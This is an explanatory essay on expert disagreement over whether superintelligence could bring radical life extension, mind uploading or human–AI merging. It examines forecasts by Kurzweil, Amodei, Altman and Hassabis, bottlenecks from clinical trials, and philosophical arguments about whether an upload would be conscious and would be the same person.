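# Expert disagreement over radical life extension, mind uploading and merging with AI after superintelligence

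## The three predicted transformations and what is disputed about them

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human experts in nearly every intellectual task. Several prominent technologists expect it to let people live far longer than anyone has so far, copy their minds into computers, or join their brains to AI systems. Other researchers doubt some or all of this. Some think biology rules it out, some think it is very far off, and some think the ideas are too vague to forecast.

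Mind uploading builds on whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's causal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. Uploading also aims to transfer the person's mind and identity to the computer. Technicians might scan the brain of a woman with a fatal illness and run the resulting model, which then greets her husband by name and describes their wedding. This would leave open whether the woman herself had survived.

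Merging with AI would keep the living brain and connect it to AI systems so closely that they work as one mind. For example, an engineer wondering whether a bridge will hold would get the answer like any other thought, and could not tell how much of the calculation her own neurons did. This would require some form of brain–computer interface, a device that records from or stimulates the brain and exchanges signals with a computer.

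Radical life extension is harder to define because futurists and demographers use the phrase differently. Futurists mean people living far beyond the record lifespan of 122 years, for example to 150, while demographers mean life expectancy rising by about three years per decade. Demographers usually measure period life expectancy, which is how long people would live on average if a given year's death rates at each age stayed fixed.

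The twentieth century brought radical life extension in the demographers' sense but not in the futurists'. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that life expectancy rose from roughly 40 years to 75 over the century. That is 3.5 years per decade, enough for a demographer to call radical, but nobody lived past 122. The reverse could also happen. Suppose a clinic gave ten thousand people in a country of 300 million a treatment that added a hundred years to each of their lives. Futurists would call that radical, but the country's average length of life would rise by little more than a day.

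A demographer who calls radical life extension implausible this century and a futurist who expects someone now alive to live to 150 may both be right. They contradict each other only if the futurist also expects life-extending treatments to reach most of the population soon.

### Who predicts what

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and computer scientist, gives the most detailed timetable. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* put human-level AI at about 2029 and the merging of humans and computers at about 2045, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The "singularity" is the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and progress becomes impossible to predict. Kurzweil still held to 2045 in an October 2025 lecture, according to MIT's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025). He expects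 molecule-sized robots to enter the brain through its capillaries in the 2030s and connect it to the cloud.

In the same lecture, Kurzweil forecast that longevity escape velocity would arrive by roughly 2032, starting with the people most diligent about their health. Escape velocity is the point at which medical progress adds more than one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. Kurzweil's *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil*, a book extract from June 2024, had put the date "around 2030", so it slipped by about two years in sixteen months. The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* (2026) still gives 2032. Kurzweil does not promise immortality. When the host of the radio programme Science Friday recalled an earlier prediction that people might live forever, he answered that this was not exactly the claim. But the 2024 book includes the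 suggestion that the first person to reach 1,000 may already have been born, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024).

In an October 2024 essay, Amodei expects the human lifespan to double to about 150 within five to ten years of the arrival of "powerful AI". This is close to superintelligence, as it means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies. He writes that escape velocity might follow, with "no guarantee" that biology permits it. He calls the doubling "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the last century, but that trend is weaker support than it seems. As he acknowledges, the earlier gain came mostly from preventing premature deaths, many of them in childhood. A child saved by a vaccine goes on to live to 75 or 80, but getting to 150 requires slowing ageing itself, which the old trend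 does not measure.

Amodei's more recent statement is vaguer. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay, calls it "possible" that a few years of fast medical progress would greatly increase the lifespan, but gives no figure. It says uploads might "someday" help humanity past its physical limits, but carry risks he finds "disquieting". The essay is about the dangers of AI, so the change of tone may reflect the subject more than a change of mind.

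Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, said in an April 2025 interview that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade (CBS News, *What's next in artificial intelligence*). He has since left the daily running of DeepMind, but he chairs its board, serves as Alphabet's chief scientist and still heads the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs (Exame, *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos*, 2026). In November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding, and Hassabis again described the mission as solving all disease (NDTV Profit, *Can AI Solve All Disease?*). The company's own drug candidates were then still on their way to human trials.

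Hassabis's goal of curing every disease is different from enabling people to reach 150, although people often group him with those who predict very long lives. How far the first would lead to the second depends partly on whether ageing counts as a disease. Friend (2025) notes in *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* that the US drug regulator does not classify it as one.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, argued in *The Merge* (December 2017) that humans had already begun to merge with AI, because phones tell people what to do and search engines shape what they think. He wrote that the merge could later involve electrodes in the brain, or just very close friendship with a chatbot. He thought a merge was probably the best case for humanity, since two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he said high-bandwidth brain–computer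 interfaces might exist by 2035, and he expected some people to "plug in" and many others to live much as before.

In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wants tools that "augment and elevate people" and does not want to build entities that replace them, which The Nation (2026) contrasted with the 2017 post. But in July he told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Neither remark has much to do with merging in the strict sense of one mind made from a brain and an AI. Phones and chatbot friends do not meet that standard, so Altman can say that the merge began years ago and Kurzweil can put it in 2045 without disagreeing about any fact.

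### Five questions inside the word "feasible"

Much of the dispute comes from people answering different questions with the same word. "Is it feasible?" can mean any of these:

1. Does physical law allow it?
2. Could any technology do it, given enough time and skill?
3. Would superintelligence find and build that technology?
4. By when?
5. Would the result be what people wanted?

A transformation that physics forbids cannot happen, but showing that physics allows one establishes very little about whether it will. Altman moves quickly from the premise that scientific advances eventually happen unless physical law prevents them to the conclusion that brain–machine interfaces and superhuman AI are coming. Amodei similarly argues that because some turtles live 200 years, humans cannot be at a theoretical limit. The turtles show that an animal's body can last that long, but not that anyone can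 make a human body do it.

Doubts about the technology are mostly about complexity. Eric Verdin, who runs the Buck Institute for Research on Aging in California, told Friend that biological problems get exponentially harder the deeper researchers go. The philosopher Clas Weber (2023) points out in *Could you move from your biological body to a computer?* that uploading would take more than a static map of the brain. Researchers would also need to observe single neurons in action, and it isn't obvious that they will manage this in the near future. Superintelligence might overcome such obstacles, or slow experiments might delay it for decades. Amodei himself expects the pace of the physical world to limit it.

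Forecasters pay the least attention to the last question, although it may matter most to the patient. By Friend's figures, Americans now die at 77 on average, after twelve years of bad health, and few would want a medicine that extended only those bad years. Amodei worries that efforts to make people smarter could also make them less stable or hungrier for power. Uploading raises a more serious worry, that the person may die while a copy lives on.

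Kurzweil and Weber both think the technology for uploading could arrive within the lifetimes of people already born or soon to be, but they differ on whether a person would survive the process. Kurzweil expects mind back-ups to become realistic around the mid-2040s, and Weber thinks our children or grandchildren might see uploading. Kurzweil asks how people could die at all once they have backed themselves up, which assumes that the back-up is the same person, though a few paragraphs later he grants that this is a question for philosophy and leaves it open. Weber doubts that anyone would survive as an upload, and would take the risk only if he were certain that his body was about to fail. In a survey asking whether uploading is feasible, both men might say yes if they took the question to be about the technology, but Weber might say no if he took it to be about survival.

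Amodei's and Kurzweil's forecasts for mind uploading conflict only if powerful AI arrives in the second half of the 2030s or later. Amodei calls uploading "almost certainly possible in principle" but thinks it will probably not happen within five to ten years of powerful AI's arrival. The earliest arrival he allowed for was 2026, in which case the ten years would end in 2036, well before Kurzweil's forecast of the mid-2040s.

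### Predictions as chains of steps

Each of these forecasts depends on several things going right. In Kurzweil's, new drugs keep people alive through the 2020s until medical nanorobots arrive in the 2030s, and the nanorobots keep them alive until back-ups arrive in the 2040s. He calls these steps "bridges", and a frail 80-year-old who misses one cannot reach the next. Amodei's forecast, which he gave at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, depends on two conditions. If AI can fit a century of biology into five to ten years, and if that century would have doubled the human lifespan, then a doubling within five to ten years is "not at all crazy", as PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* quotes him. Friend reports that Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who founded a chain of longevity clinics, was soon citing this forecast as confirmation that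 much longer lives were near, though neither condition had been shown to hold.

Two people can both think each step toward uploading is likely and still disagree about whether uploading as a whole is likely, because the chances multiply. Weber divides uploading into three assumptions: that the technology will work, that a simulated brain would have a real mind, and that this mind would be the same person. Splitting the technology into scanning the brain and running the model makes four steps. To use invented numbers, someone who gives each step a 70% chance should put the whole at 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%, while someone who gives each step 90% should put it at 66%.

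Weber also argues that no experiment can conclusively test the assumptions about mind and survival. If so, laboratory success can resolve only some of the cautious person's doubts. Even with scanning and modelling both at 100%, the combined probability is 49% if the other two steps stay at 70% each.

Plain multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, and here they are not. A superintelligence able to scan a whole human brain would probably be good at modelling one too. The sum comes out right only if each figure is the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have succeeded:

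P(all four) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1, 2 and 3)

If the first step has a 70% chance of success, and its success raises the chance of each later step to 90%, the total is 51%, more than double the earlier 24%. If we don't know how the steps depend on one another, four separate estimates of 70% only place the total between 0% and 70%. The total cannot exceed the chance of any one step. It can be zero because the four 30% chances of failure add up to more than 100%, so at least one step could fail in every case.

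An estimate based on a single chain can also be too pessimistic, because it leaves out other routes to the same end. If Kurzweil's nanorobots never work, surgeons might still connect brains to AI with implanted electrodes. If two independent routes each have a 24% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 42%.

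## Whether superintelligence could speed up biology and neuroscience enough

No known physical law forbids a human body from lasting 150 years, a computer from running a model of a brain, or a brain and an AI from working as one mind. If physics allows all three, achieving them would still take a great deal of research, and superintelligence could supply enormous numbers of researchers. How soon they would get results depends on how much of the research time is spent waiting for experiments rather than thinking.

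### The compressed century

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the most detailed case for a large speed-up. They measure AI's research effort by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year while the computing power available to run models was growing 2.5-fold. AI's share of the total starts small, but once it equals the human share, total research effort grows at close to AI's rate.

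Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because the easiest discoveries come first and people working at the same time get in one another's way. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century's worth of technological progress. In their cautious scenario, effort grows fivefold a year for a decade after AI matches human researchers, or about ten million-fold in total. They then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, but the growth in the cautious scenario is still about 1,000 times larger.

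The allowance for experiments is the weak point, because it rests on the assumption that extra thinking can substitute for slow experiments. If a trial takes five years however clever its designers are, no amount of thinking will make up for the delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly accept this. They expect drug development to speed up less than mathematics, and they point out that the world could make a century's worth of progress in a decade with none in medicine, if other fields advanced enough. A reader could therefore accept their whole argument and still expect little change in how long people live.

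Amodei claims that powerful AI would deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that more than half of the progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. He thinks cleverer researchers would have made many of these discoveries sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. The same few people often make several such discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries are also independent, so AI could pursue them at the same time.

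From this he guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times faster. He is very sceptical that it could achieve a century of progress in one year, since too many experiments would have to work the first time. The CRISPR story supports his point about the delay before someone has the idea, but it isn't evidence about the years of testing that follow.

### What limits the returns to intelligence

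An air force that is short of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei uses this comparison to ask what would hold research back once intelligence was plentiful, and he lists five things. He applies them mostly to biology in general. Applied to the three transformations, they look roughly like this:

| Limit | Ageing | Whole brain emulation | Merging with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | A treatment's full effect takes decades to appear | Scanning takes time, but researchers can test a finished model at computer speed | Healing after surgery and learning to use an implant go at the body's pace |
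| Missing data | No agreed measure shows how fast a person is ageing | A static map leaves out how neurons behave in action | Nobody can yet record most of a living brain's neurons at once |
| Intrinsic complexity | Many processes interact, so correcting one may disturb others | Small errors in the model may build up | Brains differ, so a device must adapt to each one |
| Human constraints | Regulators require trials, and healthy people accept little risk | Few people would volunteer for a scan that destroys the brain | Healthy people may refuse brain surgery |
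| Physical laws | None known rules out a much longer life | Nobody may be able to recover what a damaged brain has lost | Implants take up space and give off heat in living tissue |

Slow trials are mainly a problem for life extension and merging with AI. Someone who built an emulation of a mouse could compare its behaviour with the real mouse's the same afternoon. The hard part would be collecting enough data to build it. Complexity may also matter less for emulation than it seems, because a model of a woman's brain would only need to produce a sentence she might well have said, not predict her exact next one.

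Amodei expects shortages of things other than intelligence to limit progress at first, and AI to gradually find ways around them, except where physical laws make that impossible. For example, AI might make it possible to learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals, or it might help improve the clinical trial system.

### The case for slower change

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish four stages: inventing AI methods, building products with them, individuals or firms deciding to adopt those products, and their use spreading through society. They argue that this spread is slow wherever mistakes are dangerous. Medicine is one such field. *Prospect* reports that they have studied hospital systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis, that these systems often failed in real use, and that they expect AI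 to take decades to transform most fields.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, argues that AI's effects will be gradual even if its abilities advance rapidly, because many of the limits lie outside the AI systems. For example, an AI cannot remove a legal requirement for a clinical trial by redesigning itself. The guide also finds that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that were not slowing it down, because earlier technology had already made them fast.

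This argument is about society as a whole, so it bears more on average lifespans than on how long the first few patients might live. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Narayanan, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra similarly separates the question of where AI's first drastic effects will appear from that of when the most cautious users will catch up. Rich volunteers could avoid the regulator's delay by taking an untested drug, but they would still have to wait to find out whether it worked.

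Amodei adds that medicine has been better than most fields at putting its inventions to use, because doctors generally prescribe good drugs once they exist. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea, so they are not really forecasting what would follow from it. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

People who work on drugs and ageing place the delay earlier, in the research. Verdin thinks biological problems get harder the deeper researchers go. Amodei reports a common view among biologists that AI can analyse data better but cannot produce more or better data. He replies that he means AI that does a biologist's whole job, including inventing instruments and directing experiments. That is a fair answer to the objection about data, but it is less convincing about how long the work takes. Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs the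 drug company Insilico Medicine, says AI gets his firm from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months. "But after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic," he told reporters, as quoted in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026).

### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a drug takes ten years from first idea to approval, and six of those years are trials that nobody can hurry. If AI does the other four years' work ten times faster, the programme takes 6.4 years, which makes it 1.56 times as fast. If AI does that work instantly, the programme still takes six years, and the speed-up is only 1.67. In general:

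speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / s)

Here w is the share of the original time that is unavoidable waiting, and s is how many times faster everything else goes. The overall speed-up stays below 1/w, however large s becomes. Fitting a century of work into a decade therefore requires w to be under 10%, which means less than one year of waiting in a programme that would originally have taken ten years.

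Amodei comes close to assuming this in his forecast, since he thinks good drugs could get from start to finish in about a year. In his view, trials are slow mostly because today's drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to tell a small benefit from chance. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. But a vaccine trial during a pandemic produces results quickly because many of the unvaccinated volunteers soon fall ill, whereas the harm from ageing builds up over decades.

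The formula gives the length of one programme, but AI could run a thousand at once. It could also choose better candidates. As an invented example, if one drug in ten now passes its trials and AI raised that to five in ten, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs. But researchers couldn't use the results of one programme to design others running at the same time. Ten programmes that each build on the last would take a century at ten years each. Shortening each to six years would cut the total to sixty years, but only one would finish within a decade.

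Much therefore depends on how many rounds of learning it would take to extend life greatly. Amodei expects "a few tries" per drug to be enough. Those would fit easily into his timeframe if each trial took one year, but not if each took six.

### Shortcuts through the trials

Researchers could shorten a trial by enrolling more people, but the drug would have less time to work. Kritchevsky, Zamora and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Appropriate Clinical Trial Endpoints for Geroscience Trials*, cite a planned study of metformin, a diabetes drug, that would need 3,000 people for five years to detect a 20% reduction in a group of age-related diseases and deaths. If a drug halved the speed of ageing, the people taking it would be biologically two and a half years younger than the others after five years, but only six months younger after one. The difference in their health would be smaller too,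 so a one-year trial would need many more than 15,000 people, the number that would give the same total person-years as the planned study. A drug that reversed ageing might show its effect sooner.

Another way is to use a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Trials of osteoporosis drugs can be much smaller if researchers measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures. Amodei guesses that a reliable surrogate for ageing may be the most important thing the field needs. It would have to stay reliable once people were developing drugs to change it, since a drug might shift the measurement without slowing ageing.

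No such measure has been accepted, and 94% of the experts whom Kritchevsky and colleagues surveyed agreed that no single biological marker could settle whether a treatment slows ageing. The US drug regulator expects several trials to show that changes in a surrogate reliably predict the real benefit. Kritchevsky and colleagues think a surrogate for ageing is unlikely to emerge until some treatment has shown a benefit in a randomised trial. The first successful treatment would therefore have to be tested for the benefit itself, and only later ones could be tested with a surrogate. If that first trial took five years, it would use up between half and all of Amodei's five-to-ten-year window.

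Even then, a marker that predicted disease in 70-year-olds over five years might not predict who would reach 150, because nobody has lived that long. A 60-year-old who started treatment today would have to live another ninety years to show that people could reach that age. Amodei concedes in a footnote that scientists might double the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years without yet knowing it.

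Simulation could in principle replace much of the waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulations to replace some physical experiments, such as those on how the body absorbs and clears a drug. A simulation of ageing would have to predict a treatment's effects on a whole person over decades. Its builders would need to check it against results from real people, which is much the same problem as with a surrogate. Narayanan told Cotra that truly convincing simulations would be strong evidence against the idea that the outside world limits the speed of progress. They were discussing how AI systems learn practical tasks, but the same test makes sense for medicine.

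A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei is too cautious, and doubts that anyone can be confident there is no way to speed up or get around the bottlenecks he identifies. That is reasonable, especially for AI well beyond the level Amodei describes. But not knowing whether a shortcut exists is a reason to be very uncertain about dates, and doesn't support any particular early one.

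### Rentosertib

Insilico's rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows which stages of drug development currently take the most time. The disease scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico used AI to identify the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, at the end of 2019, and then to help design a molecule to block it.

The drug's small, short mid-stage trial had 71 patients. After 12 weeks, those on the 60 mg daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo had lost 20.3 millilitres, according to Respiratory Therapy. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the investigators called for longer and larger trials. In China, the company then skipped a stage and went straight to Phase 3, the large trial that normally comes before approval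 (Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*).

The first Phase 3 patient received the drug on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval three to four years after the start of the trial if all goes well, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). The company's schedule, which Proffitt sets out, puts approval in September 2030, nearly eleven years after the AI found the target. If the AI took 18 months to produce the candidate, doing that step instantly would have shortened the whole process by about 14%.

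The schedule also partly supports the optimists. Of the 48 months from first patient to approval, the company allows about 26 for recruiting 320 patients. Each patient then takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The remaining ten months or so are for analysis, the application and the regulator's review. Only the year of treatment depends on the pace of human biology, so faster recruitment and paperwork could make this stage up to four times as fast. More hospitals and willing patients would help, and AI might too.

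This lung disease progresses fast enough for a year of treatment to show a difference, but healthy people age far more slowly, so an ageing trial could not count on results so soon. Insilico does have ambitions to treat ageing, and it reports that rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six "ageing clocks", which estimate age from molecules in the body. Nobody has yet validated these candidate surrogates. Zhavoronkov says TNIK "looks like a longevity target" but that proving it will take multiple experiments. The Phase 3 trial will not settle whether the drug would help healthy people live longer.

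### The contrast with mathematics

AI has recently advanced much faster in mathematics, where research needs no laboratory or patients, than in biology and medicine. Dasey, in *AI Acceleration Has Natural Speed Bumps*, attributes the difference to how results are checked. A computer program can verify a proof almost at once, while researchers running a clinical trial have to wait for patients to enrol and for their disease to progress.

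AI's speed in mathematics supports one premise of the compressed century, that AI can come up with good ideas quickly, but it is not evidence that trials can run faster. Some problems in biology also have answers that can be checked quickly, so the contrast with mathematics doesn't show that biology must stay slow. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate would in some ways have taken laboratories millions of researcher-years. AlphaFold could learn from the many structures that laboratories had already determined experimentally, whereas ageing researchers have no comparable set of treatments known to slow human ageing. According to Kritchevsky and colleagues, as of early 2025 no rigorous randomised trial had tested whether targeting the mechanisms of ageing can hold off several diseases of old age at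 once.

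## Whether an uploaded or merged person would be conscious and the same person

Suppose superintelligence overcomes all these delays and the emulation of the woman with the fatal illness works perfectly. Her husband could still wonder whether the emulation feels anything and, if it does, whether it is his wife.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, separates the question of whether an upload would be conscious from the question of whether it would be the same person. A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. For example, a conscious person who touches a hot stove feels pain as well as pulling their hand back. Being the same person requires more than being exactly alike. Identical twins could match molecule for molecule and still be two people, and if one died, the other's survival would not save her. An upload might therefore be conscious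 and have all the original person's memories, yet be a different person.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Functionalists think consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever they are made of. Computational functionalists add that running the right computation is enough, which is what an emulation on an ordinary computer would need. One of the best-known arguments on their side comes from Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. The argument assumes that a silicon duplicate of a brain would feel nothing, and then looks for trouble:

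1. A surgeon replaces one neuron with a chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The rest of the brain carries on as before, so the patient behaves as before.
2. The surgeon repeats this until no neurons remain. The patient now has the silicon brain that, by assumption, feels nothing.
3. Somewhere along the way, experience must have either stopped suddenly or faded.
4. If it stopped suddenly, swapping a single neuron switched off a whole field of experience. The surgeon could even replace that neuron bit by bit, until a few molecules made the difference. No known fundamental law of nature has jumps like that.
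5. If it faded, some patient in the middle has only dim experiences. Chalmers imagines this patient, Joe, at a basketball game. Joe sees pale pink shirts and feels a slight twinge in his head, but he raves about the bright red and complains of a throbbing headache. He reasons perfectly well, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he feels.
6. Both outcomes are hard to believe, so experience probably survives the whole procedure.

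A second thought experiment is meant to show that the duplicate's experiences would also be of the same kind. Suppose the duplicate saw blue where the patient sees red. If the brain were replaced 10% at a time, the colour experienced would have to differ noticeably between at least two neighbouring stages. The surgeon could then fit a switch that moves control of that tenth of the brain between neurons and chips. Flipping it would make an apple look blue to the patient instead of red, yet the patient would notice nothing, because the rest of the brain would receive the same signals either way.

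Chalmers presents this as an argument for what is plausible, not as a proof. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) lists gradual replacement among experts' reasons for thinking that computers could be conscious. One can reject the argument at several steps.

One disputed assumption is that a chip could do everything a neuron does. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) collects reasons to doubt this in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Neurons use nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to prevent damaging chemicals from building up inside them, so their signalling is tied to their upkeep. If chips cannot match these functions, the patient's behaviour will change, and we lose the reason to think the patient's experience stays the same.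 Chalmers replies that his principle covers only duplicates with the same organisation. This defends the principle, but it doesn't show that a patient's experience would stay the same in an emulation that is only approximate.

According to Seth, the philosopher Ned Block thinks the argument assumes its conclusion. If experience depends on living tissue, Joe's experience would change, and he might not notice. Some blind patients, for example, insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that, unlike Joe, these patients have impaired reasoning. The strength of this reply depends on how much we trust healthy people's judgements about their own experience.

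John Searle, another philosopher, imagines a patient who does notice. She realises she is going blind and tries to scream, but hears her own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done anyway, so nothing in her brain could correspond to the panic. This seems right, unless beliefs can change independently of the brain. A more recent paper, *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, argues without appealing to such hidden panic that one can reject Chalmers's conclusion if consciousness has vague boundaries and conscious brain activity has a certain holistic structure.

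### Why an exact emulation might feel nothing

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), Searle imagines a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following an English rulebook. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. Searle extends the argument to brain emulation by replacing the rulebook with a system of water pipes that has one connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man produces correct answers by turning the right taps, but Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

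The usual reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand. But this assumes that any understanding in the man's head would be his own, which Searle's opponents deny. Chalmers also points out that a hundred billion neurons produce experience, which is just as odd as such a system doing so.

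Searle also pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. But a simulated computer does compute. We therefore need to know whether consciousness is more like wetness or computing, and neither example shows which.

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts the body's state to keep it alive, and suggests that emotions feel good or bad because they are part of this regulation. Every cell also keeps itself alive by continually rebuilding itself from its own materials. A computer doesn't do this, and the brain's software can't be cleanly separated from its hardware at any level. Seth doesn't think adding a simulated body would solve the problem, because a simulated stomach doesn't digest anything.

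Seth says that his arguments make computational functionalism less plausible but don't disprove it. Kleiner's commentary, *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material as a reason to doubt that anyone can draw a convincing line between living and non-living systems. Even if our feelings grew out of keeping a body alive, it wouldn't follow that nothing else could have feelings.

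Integrated information theory has more definite implications for emulation. It defines Φ (phi) as how much a system, as a whole, constrains its own past and future states beyond what its parts do separately. According to the theory, a set of parts is conscious if its Φ is higher than that of any overlapping set. Brains should have high Φ because they are full of feedback loops. In a computer, each transistor responds to only a few others, so Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, suspect that the machine would break up into many tiny units with very low Φ, whatever software it ran. They argue that emulating a brain would not make the computer conscious, just as simulating a star does not bend space around it.

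In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) compared a system of simple on–off units with a basic computer that simulated it perfectly. They showed that the two differ in experience if integrated information theory is true, and inferred that a computer might even simulate all our neurons without having our experience. The theory still allows for consciousness in silicon. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its physical parts affected one another much as neurons do. If the theory is true, whether an uploaded person would be conscious therefore depends on how the hardware is wired.

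In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2015) uses gradual replacement to argue against Tononi's integrated information theory, which holds that a simulated brain on a conventional computer would not be conscious. He imagines that someone secretly replaces Tononi's brain with software, bit by bit. The resulting Twin Tononi still insists that he is conscious and still defends the theory. When he sees a scan showing that software now does all his thinking, he has to reject the scan, his own consciousness or the theory's claim about simulations, and Shanahan expects him to reject the claim. A defender of the theory can reply that the twin is wrong about being conscious, but then it is hard to explain how the real Tononi knows better, since both men make the same claims for matching reasons and neither has measured his own Φ, the quantity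 the theory equates with consciousness.

Shanahan also imagines offering Tononi $10,000 to be tortured while running as software, with the memory wiped before his neurons take over again. If Tononi's theory is true, he would feel nothing and keep the money, yet Shanahan predicts that nobody would accept. He is probably right, but a refusal would only show that people aren't certain of the theory, since even someone who was 95% sure of it might turn the offer down.

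### Which copy is you?

If emulations are conscious and the scanner leaves the woman's brain unharmed, starting two emulations from the same scan would result in three people who remember the wedding. The two emulations, one in a simulated garden and the other in a simulated library, would also remember lying down in the scanner and waking up somewhere else.

The emulations in the garden and the library cannot both be the woman in the ordinary sense, because they would then be the same person as each other, yet they have spent the night in different places and now know different things. Nothing favours one emulation over the other, so it is natural to say that neither is her and that she is still in her hospital bed. If she later dies, nothing changes inside the computers at that moment, so it is hard to see how either emulation could become her. By the same reasoning, a scan that destroyed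 her brain would have killed her and left a replica. This is the main argument against destructive uploading in Chalmers's 2014 essay.

Whether this is right depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Some philosophers think it takes the survival of the brain or body. Others think it takes psychological continuity, meaning that later memories, beliefs and character resemble the earlier ones and come from them in the right way. A third group picks out whichever later being is the closest continuation of the original. Michael Cerullo thinks one person can continue along several branches. Derek Parfit thought that identity is not what matters in survival. They judge the cases roughly like this:

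| View | Brain unharmed, two emulations | Brain destroyed, one emulation | Brain destroyed, two emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily continuity | She is the woman in bed | She has died | She has died |
| Psychological continuity | All three qualify, a contradiction | She is the emulation | Both qualify, a contradiction |
| Closest continuer | She is the woman in bed | She is the emulation | A tie, so no clear answer |
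| Branching identity | She continues as all three | She continues as the emulation | She continues as both |
| Parfit | What matters continues in all three | What matters continues in the emulation | What matters continues in both |

The philosopher Eric Olson says it is widely assumed that psychological continuity makes someone the same person, and that if this is correct, the person in the computer would be you. The duplication case shows that this view needs an extra rule for copies. One such rule identifies the person with the closest continuer, but it makes a person's survival depend on events elsewhere. The woman might survive as a single emulation, but not if a technician next door had started a second.

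Cerullo avoids this by giving up the idea that a person can continue as only one individual. But the emulations in the garden and the library are still two people with different thoughts, so he has to explain in what sense both are her. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* does this with the distinction between a type and its tokens, such as a novel and its copies, though I suspect most people would not be comforted to hear that they are a type. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract in the way types are, and that the leading theories of personal identity assume they are not.

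Parfit keeps the ordinary logic of identity, so on his view the woman is not identical to either emulation. But she is related to both in the way that makes ordinary survival worth caring about, so a destructive scan followed by one emulation could be about as good as living on. *Realism about the external world* (2026) links Parfit to the "bundle" theory of the self, which allows that in some cases there is no fact about whether the original person survived. Parfit's view leaves practical questions open, such as who owns the woman's house and who is married to her husband.

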